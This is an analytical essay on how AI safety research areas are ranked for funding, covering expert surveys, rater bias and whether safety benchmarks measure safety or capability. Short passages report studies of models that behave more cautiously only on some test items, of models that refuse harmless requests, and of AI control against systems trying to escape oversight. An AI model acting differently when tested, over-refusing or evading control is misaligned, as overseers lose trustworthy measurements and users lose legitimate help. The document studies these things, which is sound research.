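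There is a reasonable case for adding the ratings instead of multiplying them. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. If raters treat each step on the agreement scale as a constant multiple, O'Brien and colleagues should have added the ratings too. Multiplying makes more sense if raters treat each step as an equal amount and the scale starts from a true zero. The survey data do not show how raters understood the steps.

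Because the promise score multiplies average importance by average tractability, it also leaves out whether the raters who consider an area important are the ones who consider it tractable. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for both and another gives it 1 for both. The averages are 3 and 3, so the promise score is 9, but the raters' individual products are 25 and 1, which average 13. If one rater had instead answered 5 and 1 and the other 1 and 5, the promise score would still be 9, but both individual products would be 5.

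The units do not cancel either, because the importance statement is about the value of a complete solution in use, while the tractability statement is only about advances. A $10 million grant might solve 30 per cent of the problem in one area, but in another it might pay for a better benchmark and solve 2 per cent. A rater could strongly agree with both statements for both areas and give each the maximum promise score of 25, although the first grant would solve 15 times as large a share of its problem. The difference in value would be even larger if developers were less likely to adopt the second area's results.

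The forum post *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) describes two mistakes. One is to value the solution to a broad problem but count only the narrow group of people who work on it explicitly, which makes the area look both important and neglected. The other is to credit an approach with fully solving a problem it could only partly solve. The post's author doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk from rogue AI agents close to zero, and recommends valuing only the part of a problem that the chosen approach can address. The importance statement partly avoids this by limiting the solution to the core challenges of one sub-area, but respondents still had to decide for themselves how much of the overall risk such a solution would remove.

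The return on funding also depends on when the discovery would have been made without it. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt argues that if one funder does not pay for a discovery, someone else will often make it later, in which case the grant only brings the solution forward. His simplest estimate of the return is p × B / (R × ln(y/z)), where p is the chance of success before total spending reaches y, B is the annual benefit, R is annual spending and z is total spending so far. For fusion he tries $1,000 billion of benefit a year, $5 billion of spending a year, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times today's, which gives a return of about $22 per dollar.

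If success might instead require up to 10,000 times today's total, with the same 50 per cent chance, the estimate falls only to about $11. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, because taking the logarithm shrinks even a large error about difficulty. The exceptions are problems that may be impossible or that researchers cannot yet begin to solve. This conclusion depends on his model, but it differs sharply from a score that gives tractability the same weight as importance and omits spending.

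### Whether raters allowed for existing funding

Omitting neglectedness may not be a mistake, because the tractability statement already concerns what an *additional* $10 million would achieve and so combines the last two factors of the decomposition. A rater who knows that an area has plenty of money can answer that another $10 million would change little. Adding a neglectedness term would then penalise that area twice. If the ratings were real quantities, one could calculate the value of the grant by multiplying the value of a full solution by the share of the problem that $10 million would solve, without any figure for existing spending.

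Respondents may not have made this adjustment. The descriptions they saw explained each area's research but gave no funding figures. Specialists may know who works on a topic without knowing what companies spend on it internally. The ITN pitfalls post warns that people who estimate neglectedness often overlook money from unfamiliar sources. Even a perfectly informed rater could not use a five-point scale to record that a grant would achieve 19 times as much in one area as in another.

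O'Brien and colleagues call dangerous-capability evaluations "undercapitalized" relative to their importance, but their score does not measure funding. Of 31 respondents in their survey who prioritised these and related approaches, five wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. They also mention $25 million in Open Philanthropy grants for benchmarks of LLM agents. Raters gave the related area of evaluation methodology an average tractability of 4.20, one of the higher ratings in the survey. The raters may have known about such grants and still expected more money to help, or they may not have considered them.

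Comparing the tractability ratings with estimates of past spending in each area could show whether raters allowed for crowding. If they did, areas of similar difficulty should get lower ratings where spending has been higher. But funders prefer areas where they expect progress, which could hide the adjustment or make raters appear to favour crowded areas.

A survey team could test whether raters allow for existing funding by showing half the respondents, chosen at random, an estimate of current spending before they rate an area. If that half gave well-funded areas lower ratings than the other half did, the other half had probably not fully allowed for the money already there. If the ratings were the same, respondents had either allowed for it already or did not consider it relevant. Asking how much progress $1 million, $10 million and $100 million would each produce would help distinguish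 these two explanations, because a rater who expects diminishing returns should predict less progress per dollar from the larger sums. Asking what each area will achieve with no new grant would also help.

### The AI security agenda's alternative

Gekker and colleagues include both effort and existing work in their 2026 ranking of AI security projects:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

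The researchers began with a list of 60 possible projects and five scoping interviews, for which they had sent 30 invitations. Workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then added ideas. After the researchers removed duplicates, the participants independently rated the projects' importance. Two researchers also searched for work on each project from about the past five years, counting only efforts aimed specifically at that project and large enough to make substantial progress on it. The final set contained 68 projects.

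The "+1" divides credit equally among old and new efforts, and it also makes the formula's returns roughly logarithmic. The first effort receives full credit, the second a half, the third a third, and so on. Ten efforts would receive 2.9 units of credit in total and a hundred would receive 5.2, so ten times as many efforts achieve less than twice as much. However, the count gives a small project the same weight as a very large one, and it leaves out confidential work inside companies and governments.

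The table shows the ten highest scores on each measure.

| Rank | Importance | Score | Cost-effectiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National AI deterrence strategy | 46.89 | Hub for AI security resources | 2.29 |
| 2 | Government sharing threat intelligence with AI labs | 46.75 | Auditing protocols | 1.74 |
| 3 | Rules for how AI agents interact with the outside world | 46.00 | Specifications for elite red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 1.27 |
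| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Incident response recommendations | 1.00 |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | 41.00 | Risk framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | Threat models of AI as an attacker | 0.65 |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | Incident-reporting recommendations | 0.59 |
| 8 | Auditing protocols | 36.83 | AI security standards | 0.54 |
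| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | Analysis of the effects of cyber capabilities | 0.53 |
| 10 | Provable prevention of specific AI actions | 35.20 | Standard AI security terms | 0.51 |

The cost-effective projects mostly produce documents: recommendations, specifications, standards and shared definitions. The important ones more often need government action or difficult engineering. Of the ten most important projects, only the auditing protocols score above 0.18 for cost-effectiveness.

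Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which combines effort and existing work. It is about 4 for the resource hub and about 2,000 for confidential computing. Among the 20 projects with published scores, the denominator varies by a factor of roughly 500 and importance by a factor of about five, so effort and existing work largely determine the cost-effectiveness ranking. Gekker and colleagues report that existing work had the least influence of the three inputs, which suggests that most of the denominator's variation comes from seven people's effort ratings.

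A project's cost-effectiveness score can depend heavily on what counts as part of the project, as two similar projects show. Writing recommendations for incident reporting scored 32.50 for importance, while building organisations to share information and incidents scored 37.89. The recommendations still came out about seven times more cost-effective, because the denominator in the formula was about 55 for them and about 470 for the organisations. Raters may have valued the recommendations as if companies would follow them, while the effort score covered only writing them. The researchers later merged both projects with government intelligence sharing into one priority area, which appears on both of the paper's summary lists.

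The conversion of importance ratings follows the wording of the scoring guide, but it turns a 5 into 100 and a 4 into only 10, so a project's average depends mainly on the share of raters who gave it a 5. If all ratings were whole numbers, the deterrence strategy's score must come from nine raters who gave it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Confidential computing's average and the close agreement among its raters suggest that four raters gave it a 5 and seven gave it a 4. Its average before conversion is 4.36, compared with 4.00 for the deterrence strategy, but it ranks three places lower. If two of the raters who gave it a 4 had skipped the question, its converted score would have risen to 50 and it would have ranked first.

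The formula also gives little indication of how much money a project can use. Effort in this ranking includes coordination and organisational difficulty as well as expense, so an effort score doesn't give a dollar cost. A resource hub may be an excellent use of the first few hundred thousand dollars but have no sensible use for $10 million. A foundation with that much to spend would need to estimate the return on each part of the sum. The survey's tractability statement is a step towards this because it names an amount.

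## Whether experts rate their own fields too highly

Respondents to the IAPS survey rated fields they had picked as matching their own expertise. The promise score treats a 5 from one specialist as equal to a 5 from another, even if they rated different fields. Own-field bias is a systematic error, upward or downward, in how people rate their own research area compared with others. If specialists in some fields overrate their work, those fields will rank too high whatever formula combines the ratings. For a ranking, the size of this bias matters less than whether it differs between fields.

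### How closeness to a field changes a rating

A field's average rating can be biased even when everyone answers honestly, because some specialists are more willing to respond than others. Suppose half the researchers in a field would rate its importance 5 and the other half would rate it 3, for an average of 4.0. If the first group is twice as likely to answer a survey, the average among respondents will be about 4.3. About nine in ten of the people invited to the IAPS survey did not take part, so this effect could be large there.

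Material interest can also inflate ratings. Researchers who depend on grants gain if funders favour their topic, and so do companies that sell services in that area. Even an honest expert who is unsure whether a topic deserves a 3 or a 4 may settle on the score that suits them.

Researchers can be too optimistic about their own field even when they have no money at stake. They usually spend years on a problem because they think it is important and solvable. They see every small advance, and they may give little thought to what must happen before anyone outside the field uses their results.

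But closeness to a field can also make a rater harsher. Specialists know about failed projects and results that nobody could reproduce, while an outsider may have read only the best-known papers. On the same rating form, a specialist might overrate the importance of a problem and underrate what $10 million could do about it, because they have seen earlier funding achieve little.

Against these biases stands the specialists' better information. One can weigh the two by asking how far the average of n independent ratings is likely to fall from the truth:

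expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Bias here is the error that all raters share, and variance measures how widely their individual errors spread around it. Suppose specialists all overrate their own field by 0.5 points, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. Suppose also that outsiders have no shared bias but know less, so their errors have a standard deviation of 1.2.

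| Number of raters | Expected squared error, specialists | Expected squared error, outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

These figures are invented, but in general, adding raters reduces the scatter but not their shared bias. Biased specialists may therefore do as well as impartial outsiders when each topic has three or four raters, as in much of the IAPS survey, but the outsiders would do much better with 16.

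### Who rated whom in the 2025 survey

O'Brien and colleagues started their invitation list with each example paper's first author and some experienced co-authors, then added people through literature searches and specialists' advice. A researcher could therefore be invited because of a paper on AI debate, choose the category that contains debate, and rate debate. The survey did not show respondents the example papers, so at least nobody saw their own work cited beside the question.

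Respondents read on the opening page that the survey was meant to guide foundations and government agencies towards "impactful funding decisions", and that the team would use the answers in its dealings with funders. Someone rating their own sub-area was in effect advising funders whether to put $10 million into it. Where only three people rated a sub-area, one generous answer could noticeably change its overall rating.

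Respondents answered anonymously unless they chose to leave a name for follow-up. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not confirm whether experts favoured their own areas. The background questions help little because they covered broad disciplines such as machine learning rather than sub-areas. Recipients could also forward the survey, so some answers may have come from people the team never invited.

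If the team had known respondents' names, it could have compared, for example, respondents who had written debate papers with others in the scalable oversight category, who also rated debate. But it still could not have compared evaluation specialists with outsiders, because people who did not claim expertise in evaluation had no reason to open that category.

Ten people rated causal incentives, a theoretical area about designing AI systems so that they have no reason to cause harm. Their tractability ratings averaged 2.9 with a variance of 2.32, so some raters were much more hopeful than others. This could happen if a few people who work on causal incentives gave it high ratings and other theorists gave it low ones. The raters could equally have disagreed for reasons unrelated to their own research.

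### When bias changes the ranking

The team asked respondents to stick to areas that matched their expertise partly to make any bias "more uniform across areas". The reasoning is that if everyone overrates their own field by the same amount, the order of the fields should survive. For an area with true averages I and T, adding the same amount b to both gives:

(I + b) × (T + b) = I × T + b × (I + T) + b²

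The last term is the same for every area. The middle term varies, but areas with a high product usually have a high sum too, so the order changes little. For example, subtracting half a point from every average in the survey's ranking leaves the same 20 areas at the top. Their order changes only where two areas were exactly tied for 12th place, with the validation of interpretability methods moving ahead of research on how LLMs reason.

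Bias distorts the ranking much more when it differs between areas. If two areas both deserve 4.0 for importance and 4.0 for tractability, each should have a promise score of 16. But if specialists in one area add half a point to each rating, its score becomes 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25. That would put it second in the published table, while a score of 16 would be level with the area in 19th. Oversight and monitoring of LLM-agents ranks fourth, but if its nine raters alone had been half a point too generous on both statements, its corrected score of about 15.5 would put it 23rd.

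Even if all specialists tend to overrate their own fields, some ratings can be inflated more than others, because the scale stops at 5. An area that deserves 3.5 can gain half a point, but one that deserves 4.8 can gain only 0.2. This shared tendency would therefore narrow the gap between the ratings of the best areas and those of the merely good ones.

The survey results suggest that specialists differ widely in how they rate their own fields. The table shows the average of the published sub-area ratings within each of seven of the categories.

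| Category | Raters per statement | Average importance | Average tractability | Ranks of its sub-areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent interactions | 4–7 | 4.39 | 3.98 | 7–18 |
| Science of AI evaluation | 14–16 | 4.09 | 4.04 | 6–25 |
| Cybersecurity for AI models | 3–4 | 4.08 | 3.11 | 9–73 |
| Hardware and infrastructure security | 6–7 | 3.98 | 3.38 | 23–61 |
| Scalable oversight | 8–10 | 3.60 | 3.26 | 32–69 |
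| Theoretical foundations and provable safety | 10–12 | 3.50 | 3.04 | 45–72 |
| General understanding of deep learning | 3 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 68–76 |

The last row is the clearest evidence against a strong upward bias in every field. The respondents who chose deep learning theory put its four sub-areas 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th out of 76. Their low importance ratings may have been easy to give, since a theorist can value this work for scientific reasons without claiming that it prevents disasters. Their tractability ratings are stronger evidence, because the tractability statement is about what an extra $10 million would achieve. The average for two of the four sub-areas was 2.33, which leans towards disagreement and is an unlikely answer from people trying to attract grants.

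Only three people rated each of these sub-areas, though, and they may have been safety researchers who know the theory without working on it. A low rating can also be inflated, as a 2 for importance would be if the work deserved a 1.5. The row does rule out a bias strong enough to lift every field near the top.

Specialists sometimes criticize highly ranked areas too. O'Brien and colleagues report that one respondent worried that research on emergence and scaling, the top-ranked area, might also speed up the development of dangerous AI abilities and so cancel out its safety benefits.

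The survey's best-supported comparison is between evaluation and theory. In the table, evaluation averages about 0.6 points higher for importance and 1.0 higher for tractability. Bias could explain all of this gap only if evaluation specialists rated their own field more generously than theorists rated theirs by those amounts. A full point is a large difference on a five-point scale, but it is possible because the two groups are separate communities with different habits of judgement.

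Comparisons within a category are safer than comparisons between categories. If roughly the same people rated every sub-area in a category, any favour they show the whole category cancels out. Among the sub-areas on cybersecurity for AI models, quantifying cyber threats scored 18.06 and protecting models against extraction through queries scored 8.00. Enthusiasm for cybersecurity cannot explain that gap, although raters' attachment to one sub-area could.

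### Why studies of own-field bias disagree

Research on grant review and technology forecasting has found that experts sometimes rate their own fields too highly and sometimes too low. In a 2017 study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the economist Danielle Li found that reviewers favoured proposals in their own area but were also better at telling which of them were good. She judged that their expertise improved decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. Excluding everyone with a connection to a topic could therefore have made the decisions worse.

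In an experiment published in 2016, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl found that evaluators tended to give lower scores to medical research proposals that were closer to their own fields. The researchers assigned proposals to evaluators at random, so evaluators could not pick ones they already liked.

Gunther Tichy's 2004 analysis of Delphi studies, in which experts forecast the prospects of new technologies, also found too much optimism, and it was strongest among the people who claimed the most expertise. Tichy thought this was because they were personally involved in the technologies and underestimated how hard it would be to put them into use.

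These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the evaluators had different tasks. Those in the 2016 experiment read concrete proposals, in which a specialist can find more faults than an outsider can. The experts in Tichy's studies judged whole technologies, so they had no detailed plan to criticise. NIH reviewers also read concrete proposals, but they sit on standing committees whose decisions shape their own fields, so they have more reason to care which topics get funded.

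The IAPS survey most resembles the technology forecasts, because respondents rated broad topics in areas where they claimed expertise, with only a sentence or two of description and no plan to criticize. This suggests that their ratings are more likely to be too high than too low, particularly for importance, which they rated on the assumption that the problem had already been solved and the solution put to use. Harshness is more likely to affect the tractability ratings. Specialists did rate importance higher than tractability in six of the seven categories in the table above, but the two ratings measure different things, and an unbiased panel might have done the same.

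Researchers' opinions of their own papers give more precise evidence, because the papers are soon accepted or rejected. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, to estimate the probability that each of their papers would be accepted. They asked shortly after the submission deadline, and mentioned that the conference had accepted about 21 per cent of papers in recent years. They received 9,907 predictions covering 6,278 of the 9,034 submissions.

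Authors gave their papers a median 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted 25.8 per cent. More than one prediction in 20 put the chance at 100 per cent. Predictions of up to 35 per cent were fairly accurate, but above that level, papers with higher predictions were no more likely to be accepted.

Senior researchers also predicted poorly whether their papers would be accepted. Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection), so lower is better. Authors whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers scored 0.33, and those invited as ordinary reviewers scored 0.36. Both groups would have scored 0.25 by answering "50 per cent" for every paper.

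In a second survey, after authors had seen their reviews, they reported a better opinion of their paper than before in over 30 per cent of the responses about papers that the conference later rejected. In an older and much smaller survey that Rastogi and colleagues cite, three-quarters of authors at an engineering education conference rated their own paper above the average of its reviewers' ratings.

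Some of the overconfidence at NeurIPS may be an artefact of the survey. Authors who feared that reviewers might see their answers had a reason to exaggerate, despite assurances of privacy, and the survey collected only about a quarter of the possible predictions. But respondents' papers were not unusually good, since 27 per cent of the responses concerned papers that NeurIPS later accepted.

Authors did better when they compared their own papers with each other. Rastogi and colleagues asked everyone with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author's ranking matched the decisions 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Conference decisions are an unreliable guide to quality, though. When the organisers sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees,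 the committees reached different decisions on 23 per cent of those papers.

The statistician Weijie Su had already proposed using authors' rankings of their own papers to correct reviewers' scores. Rastogi and colleagues object that this treats an author's ranking as a gold standard, and that co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed 32 per cent of the time. Even imperfect rankings can be useful, though. When Su and others tried the method on papers submitted to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the authors' rankings helped to make the review scores more accurate. In a follow-up, the papers that authors had ranked highest collected more citations than those they had ranked lowest.

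Authors badly misjudge how others will rate their work, but they have some idea of which of their papers are better. The promise score averages specialists' absolute ratings and compares the averages between groups, which is less reliable than having each specialist rank the sub-areas they know. Specialists are probably less biased about a research area than authors are about their papers, though, because the area doesn't belong to them in the same way.

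### Interests and expertise in two later rankings

Gekker and colleagues are unusually open about their financial interests in their 2026 ranking of AI security projects. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing, evaluation and auditing to AI companies and governments, and two of those three co-founded it and hold shares in it. The disclosure lists four recommendations that match Irregular's business: auditing protocols, specifications for elite red-teaming, public-private investment and security standards. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that builds tools to monitor AI agents. The recommendations on risk frameworks for agents, rules for how agents interact with the outside world, and provable prevention of specific actions match its product.

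These seven projects fill five of the ten places in the paper's summary list of the most important areas. That does not establish bias, because people start companies in areas they consider important, and an impartial panel might have made the same choices. The ratings also came from a wider group of experts, not just from the companies.

Irregular's influence came earlier in the process, when its researchers helped to design the interviews and the workshop. They later helped to write and review the descriptions of the priority areas. Whoever designs such an exercise can affect which projects reach the panel and how broadly each one is defined, and a narrowly defined project tends to look cheap. RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the companies, and whether the evidence supported the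 recommendations. This is a sensible safeguard against the influence of the authors' own interests, but it cannot show whether a workshop participant rated a project highly for personal reasons. Respondents to the IAPS survey were anonymous, so funders cannot learn about their interests at all.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 Delphi study with 272 experts, does not provide a direct test of own-field bias, because participants rated the severity of only the risks they said they had expertise in, which leaves no outsiders' ratings for comparison. The number claiming expertise in each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The repeated rounds could not correct a bias shared by everyone who claimed expertise in a risk, because they saw severity ratings only from each other.

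The study acknowledges that experts may be especially worried about the risks they work on, and that those who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. It also cites forecasting research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than generalist forecasters with good track records did. If the same holds for AI safety researchers, they would tend to overrate importance, because a solution can do more good when the danger is larger.

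On one question, the whole panel saw all 24 risks and picked the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities were in the top five both on this question and on specialists' severity ratings. Specialists in competitive dynamics, a race between companies or states to deploy AI, rated it level with the most severe risks, but it missed the panel's top five. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th on specialists' severity ratings but eighth among the panel's concerns.

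If these gaps came from own-field bias, they would point in opposite directions. They may have another cause, because a person can worry about a risk for reasons that the severity scale does not capture. The paper and its main supplementary tables do not split the answers by expertise, so they do not show whether, for instance, the 84 people who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks chose that risk more often than everyone else. The data are public, so anyone could check this if the files link each person's expertise to their top three concerns.

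### How a survey could measure and correct the bias

The easiest remedy is to record expertise, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking respondents to future surveys for their areas of expertise and including the answers in the analysis. For each sub-area, the survey team could ask whether respondents have published on it or have applied for money to work on it in the past few years. Asking these as separate questions would help to distinguish enthusiasm from material interest. Respondents wouldn't need to give their names, but with three raters per sub-area the answers might still identify them, so the team would have to publish only combined results.

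Recording respondents' expertise lets researchers compare ratings within a category, but comparing categories requires some people to rate fields other than their own. A survey could ask each respondent to rate one extra category, chosen at random, and keep the "don't know" option. The invented ratings below show how the calculation works.

| Respondents | Average rating of evaluation | Average rating of theory |
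|---|---|---|
| Evaluation specialists | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Theory specialists | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Each group rates its own field half a point higher than the other group does, so the average own-field lift is 0.5. This average would be the same if one group were stricter overall. If the theorists had scored everything one point lower, the gaps would be 1.5 for evaluation and −0.5 for theory, which still average 0.5.

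Ratings of two fields are enough to estimate only the average lift, but differences in lift distort a ranking. The same four ratings could arise because a group overrates its own field or because a group is strict about everything. With a third field, each group rates two fields other than its own, and those ratings are enough to estimate how strict each group is and how outsiders compare the fields. A group's lift is what remains in its rating of its own field after accounting for both. This method assumes that outsiders don't favour or disfavour particular fields, which may be false for neighbouring fields that compete for the same grants.

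Adjusting for each rater's strictness requires fewer changes, as long as some people rate more than one category. Suppose Ana gives evaluation an average of 4.5 and scalable oversight 4.0, while Ben gives scalable oversight 3.0 and theory 2.5. In the raw ratings, evaluation leads theory by two points. But Ana rates scalable oversight, the category they share, one point higher than Ben does. Adjusting for that difference reduces evaluation's lead to one point.

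With only two raters, the difference over scalable oversight might be a real disagreement. The adjustment becomes reliable only when many people have rated more than one category. The IAPS respondents rated about ten sub-areas each, and the average category has about five, so a typical respondent probably covered about two categories. The team's raw data may therefore include enough of these overlapping ratings to attempt the adjustment.

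If respondents rated only their own fields, the adjustment would correct for how strict they are in general but not for bias toward their own field, because separating the two requires ratings from outsiders. The adjustment also assumes that each area has one true value, which raters' personal habits distort. Rastogi and colleagues question that assumption for papers, because co-authors so often disagreed about which of their joint papers was better. The assumption is no safer for research areas, where raters may disagree about which harms matter most.

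A survey could also have specialists rank the sub-areas within their own category and have a mixed panel that includes outsiders compare the categories. This would use the specialists' detailed knowledge while giving them less influence over their field's total funding. The panel would need short briefings on each category, and whoever wrote them would need to disclose their interests too.

None of these methods can show whether specialists' higher ratings are mistaken. If evaluation specialists rate evaluation half a point higher than outsiders do, they may be biased, or they may know about promising work that outsiders have not seen. Li could separate bias from knowledge at the NIH because she had a measure of how good the research turned out to be. Without a similar measure for AI safety, a survey team can estimate how much specialists and outsiders differ but cannot determine which group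 is closer to the truth.

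## Measuring progress and testing a ranking against it

The tractability statement in the IAPS survey refers to "significant, measurable advancements" but doesn't specify a measure. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents which metrics would best show progress in each sub-area, but their discussion of four leading areas includes only advice on what to fund, with no metrics. Anyone testing the ranking therefore has to choose a measure, and the result can depend on which one they choose.

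### Five candidate measures

Paper and citation counts are the easiest measures to collect. Paper counts show how much work people did in an area, and citations show whether other researchers noticed it. Both rise when an area grows, whether or not researchers solve any of its problems. Researchers can inflate both counts by splitting one result across several papers or citing their friends, and they can get a paper counted in a safety area by rewriting its introduction. Machine learning papers appear within months, but citations usually take two or three years to show which work is influential.

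It also matters who adds the citation. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) examined which company patents drew on publicly funded medical research. Patent examiners add many of the citations from one patent to another, so these may not show what the inventors used. The economists therefore counted patents that cite scientific articles, since examiners add fewer citations to articles. A rough equivalent in AI safety would be to count citations in developers' technical documents instead of in other researchers' papers.

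Gains on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, can appear within weeks of a new method. They come closer than citations to showing that the method works better. But developers can train a model on similar tasks, and researchers can report only the benchmarks where their method did well. A benchmark may also measure something other than what its name suggests.

Adoption by developers or regulators is closer to the survey's definition of importance, which assumes that someone uses the solution. Adoption often takes a year or more, and regulators usually take longer than companies. A company can mention a method in a safety document without relying on it, or adopt it because it is cheap. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that the accuracy score from BBQ, a test of social bias, is often the only bias result that companies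 publish with a new model. A count of adoptions would rate BBQ a success, even though their analysis suggests that this score tracks reasoning more closely than bias.

An assessor would also have to decide what counts as adoption. O'Brien and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute have endorsed AI control, a set of methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to escape human control. An organization may endorse a method years before anyone uses it in a product, or endorse one that nobody ever uses.

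Later expert judgement can capture what counts miss, such as a negative result that saved other researchers from a dead end, and a survey team can collect it at any date. However, assessors from the same community as the original raters may share their mistakes, and a fashionable area can seem to have advanced even if it hasn't. Assessors who remember the ranking may repeat it. Researchers could also influence assessors by publicising their work just before the assessment.

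Funders ultimately want to reduce harm, which is the hardest outcome to observe. Events that meet the survey's threshold for severe harm are rare. If research halved the yearly chance of one from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance of ten years without any would rise only from 82 to 90 per cent. Ten years without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the research had worked. Smaller incidents are more common, but companies often decide which ones to report, and better monitoring can raise the count by catching incidents that once went unnoticed.

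### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Benchmarks are the most tempting of these measures because they give quick, precise numbers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether those numbers reflect progress in safety or only growth in general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, including mathematics and exam questions, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, was each model's capabilities score. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer, and correlated the two rankings.

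| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
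| Human jailbreaks | Resists written tricks for obtaining harmful answers | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. The researchers call correlations below 0.40 low, and they conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability.

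The scoring rule can matter as much as the subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Language models' calibration correlated at 0.96 with their accuracy when measured by the Brier score, which Rastogi and colleagues used for authors' predictions. The correlation was only 0.20 when calibration was measured by a score that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score improves when a model gets more answers right, even if its confidence matches its accuracy no better than before.

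A property with a high correlation can still be valuable, since truthful models are better than untruthful ones. But if the next larger model will be more truthful anyway, a grant to improve truthfulness may only produce the gain sooner. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that persist as models grow. They also warn that grant applicants have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work, which would put some of a safety budget into research that AI companies already pay for.

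Ren and colleagues compare different models, so their method cannot show that a technique achieved nothing. Researchers could apply a new training method to one model and compare its scores before and after, which would hold general capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues accept that this helps but think researchers rarely keep doing it once a benchmark becomes popular. They also left out transparency and several other areas that had no well-established benchmarks. Some theoretical areas in the IAPS ranking, such as embedded agency, would be at least as hard to test this way.

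Later studies have found that the link to capability varies a good deal. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined AI agents are to use dangerous capabilities. Its safety scores correlated at only about 0.10 with models' ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. The study uses those ratings as a measure of general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as an alignment benchmark.

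*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, attacks succeeded less often where models scored higher on general knowledge (a correlation of −0.47). The correlation fell almost to zero (−0.03) after the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average. A model that did unusually well on knowledge in one language was therefore no harder to attack in that language. Removing the averages also removes the differences between models that Ren and colleagues studied in *Safetywashing*, so this result does not contradict theirs.

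A high score can also come from a crude strategy. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in eight benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to answer fewer harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

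Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested up to 192 models and needed three factors to describe their results: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and caution about harm that depends on context. These explained 77 per cent of the variation, while a single safety factor explained 47 per cent. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. A research area could therefore appear to make great progress or none, depending on which factor its benchmark measures.

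The same study looked for models that change their behaviour during tests. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones produces an unlikely pattern, even if its total score looks normal. A statistic based on such patterns detected at least 80 per cent of cases where models behaved more cautiously on only some items, but also flagged 10 per cent of ordinary models. The researchers had told the models to behave this way, so the method may work less well on a model that hides its behaviour without being told to.

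In the broadest of these studies, Desai and colleagues collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 after removing those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks were more likely to agree if they shared a scoring format than if they shared a concept, especially when another language model graded the answers. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because "bias" covers several different things, but a funder still cannot treat a gain on one bias benchmark as progress on bias in general.

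### Separating the grant from the area's momentum

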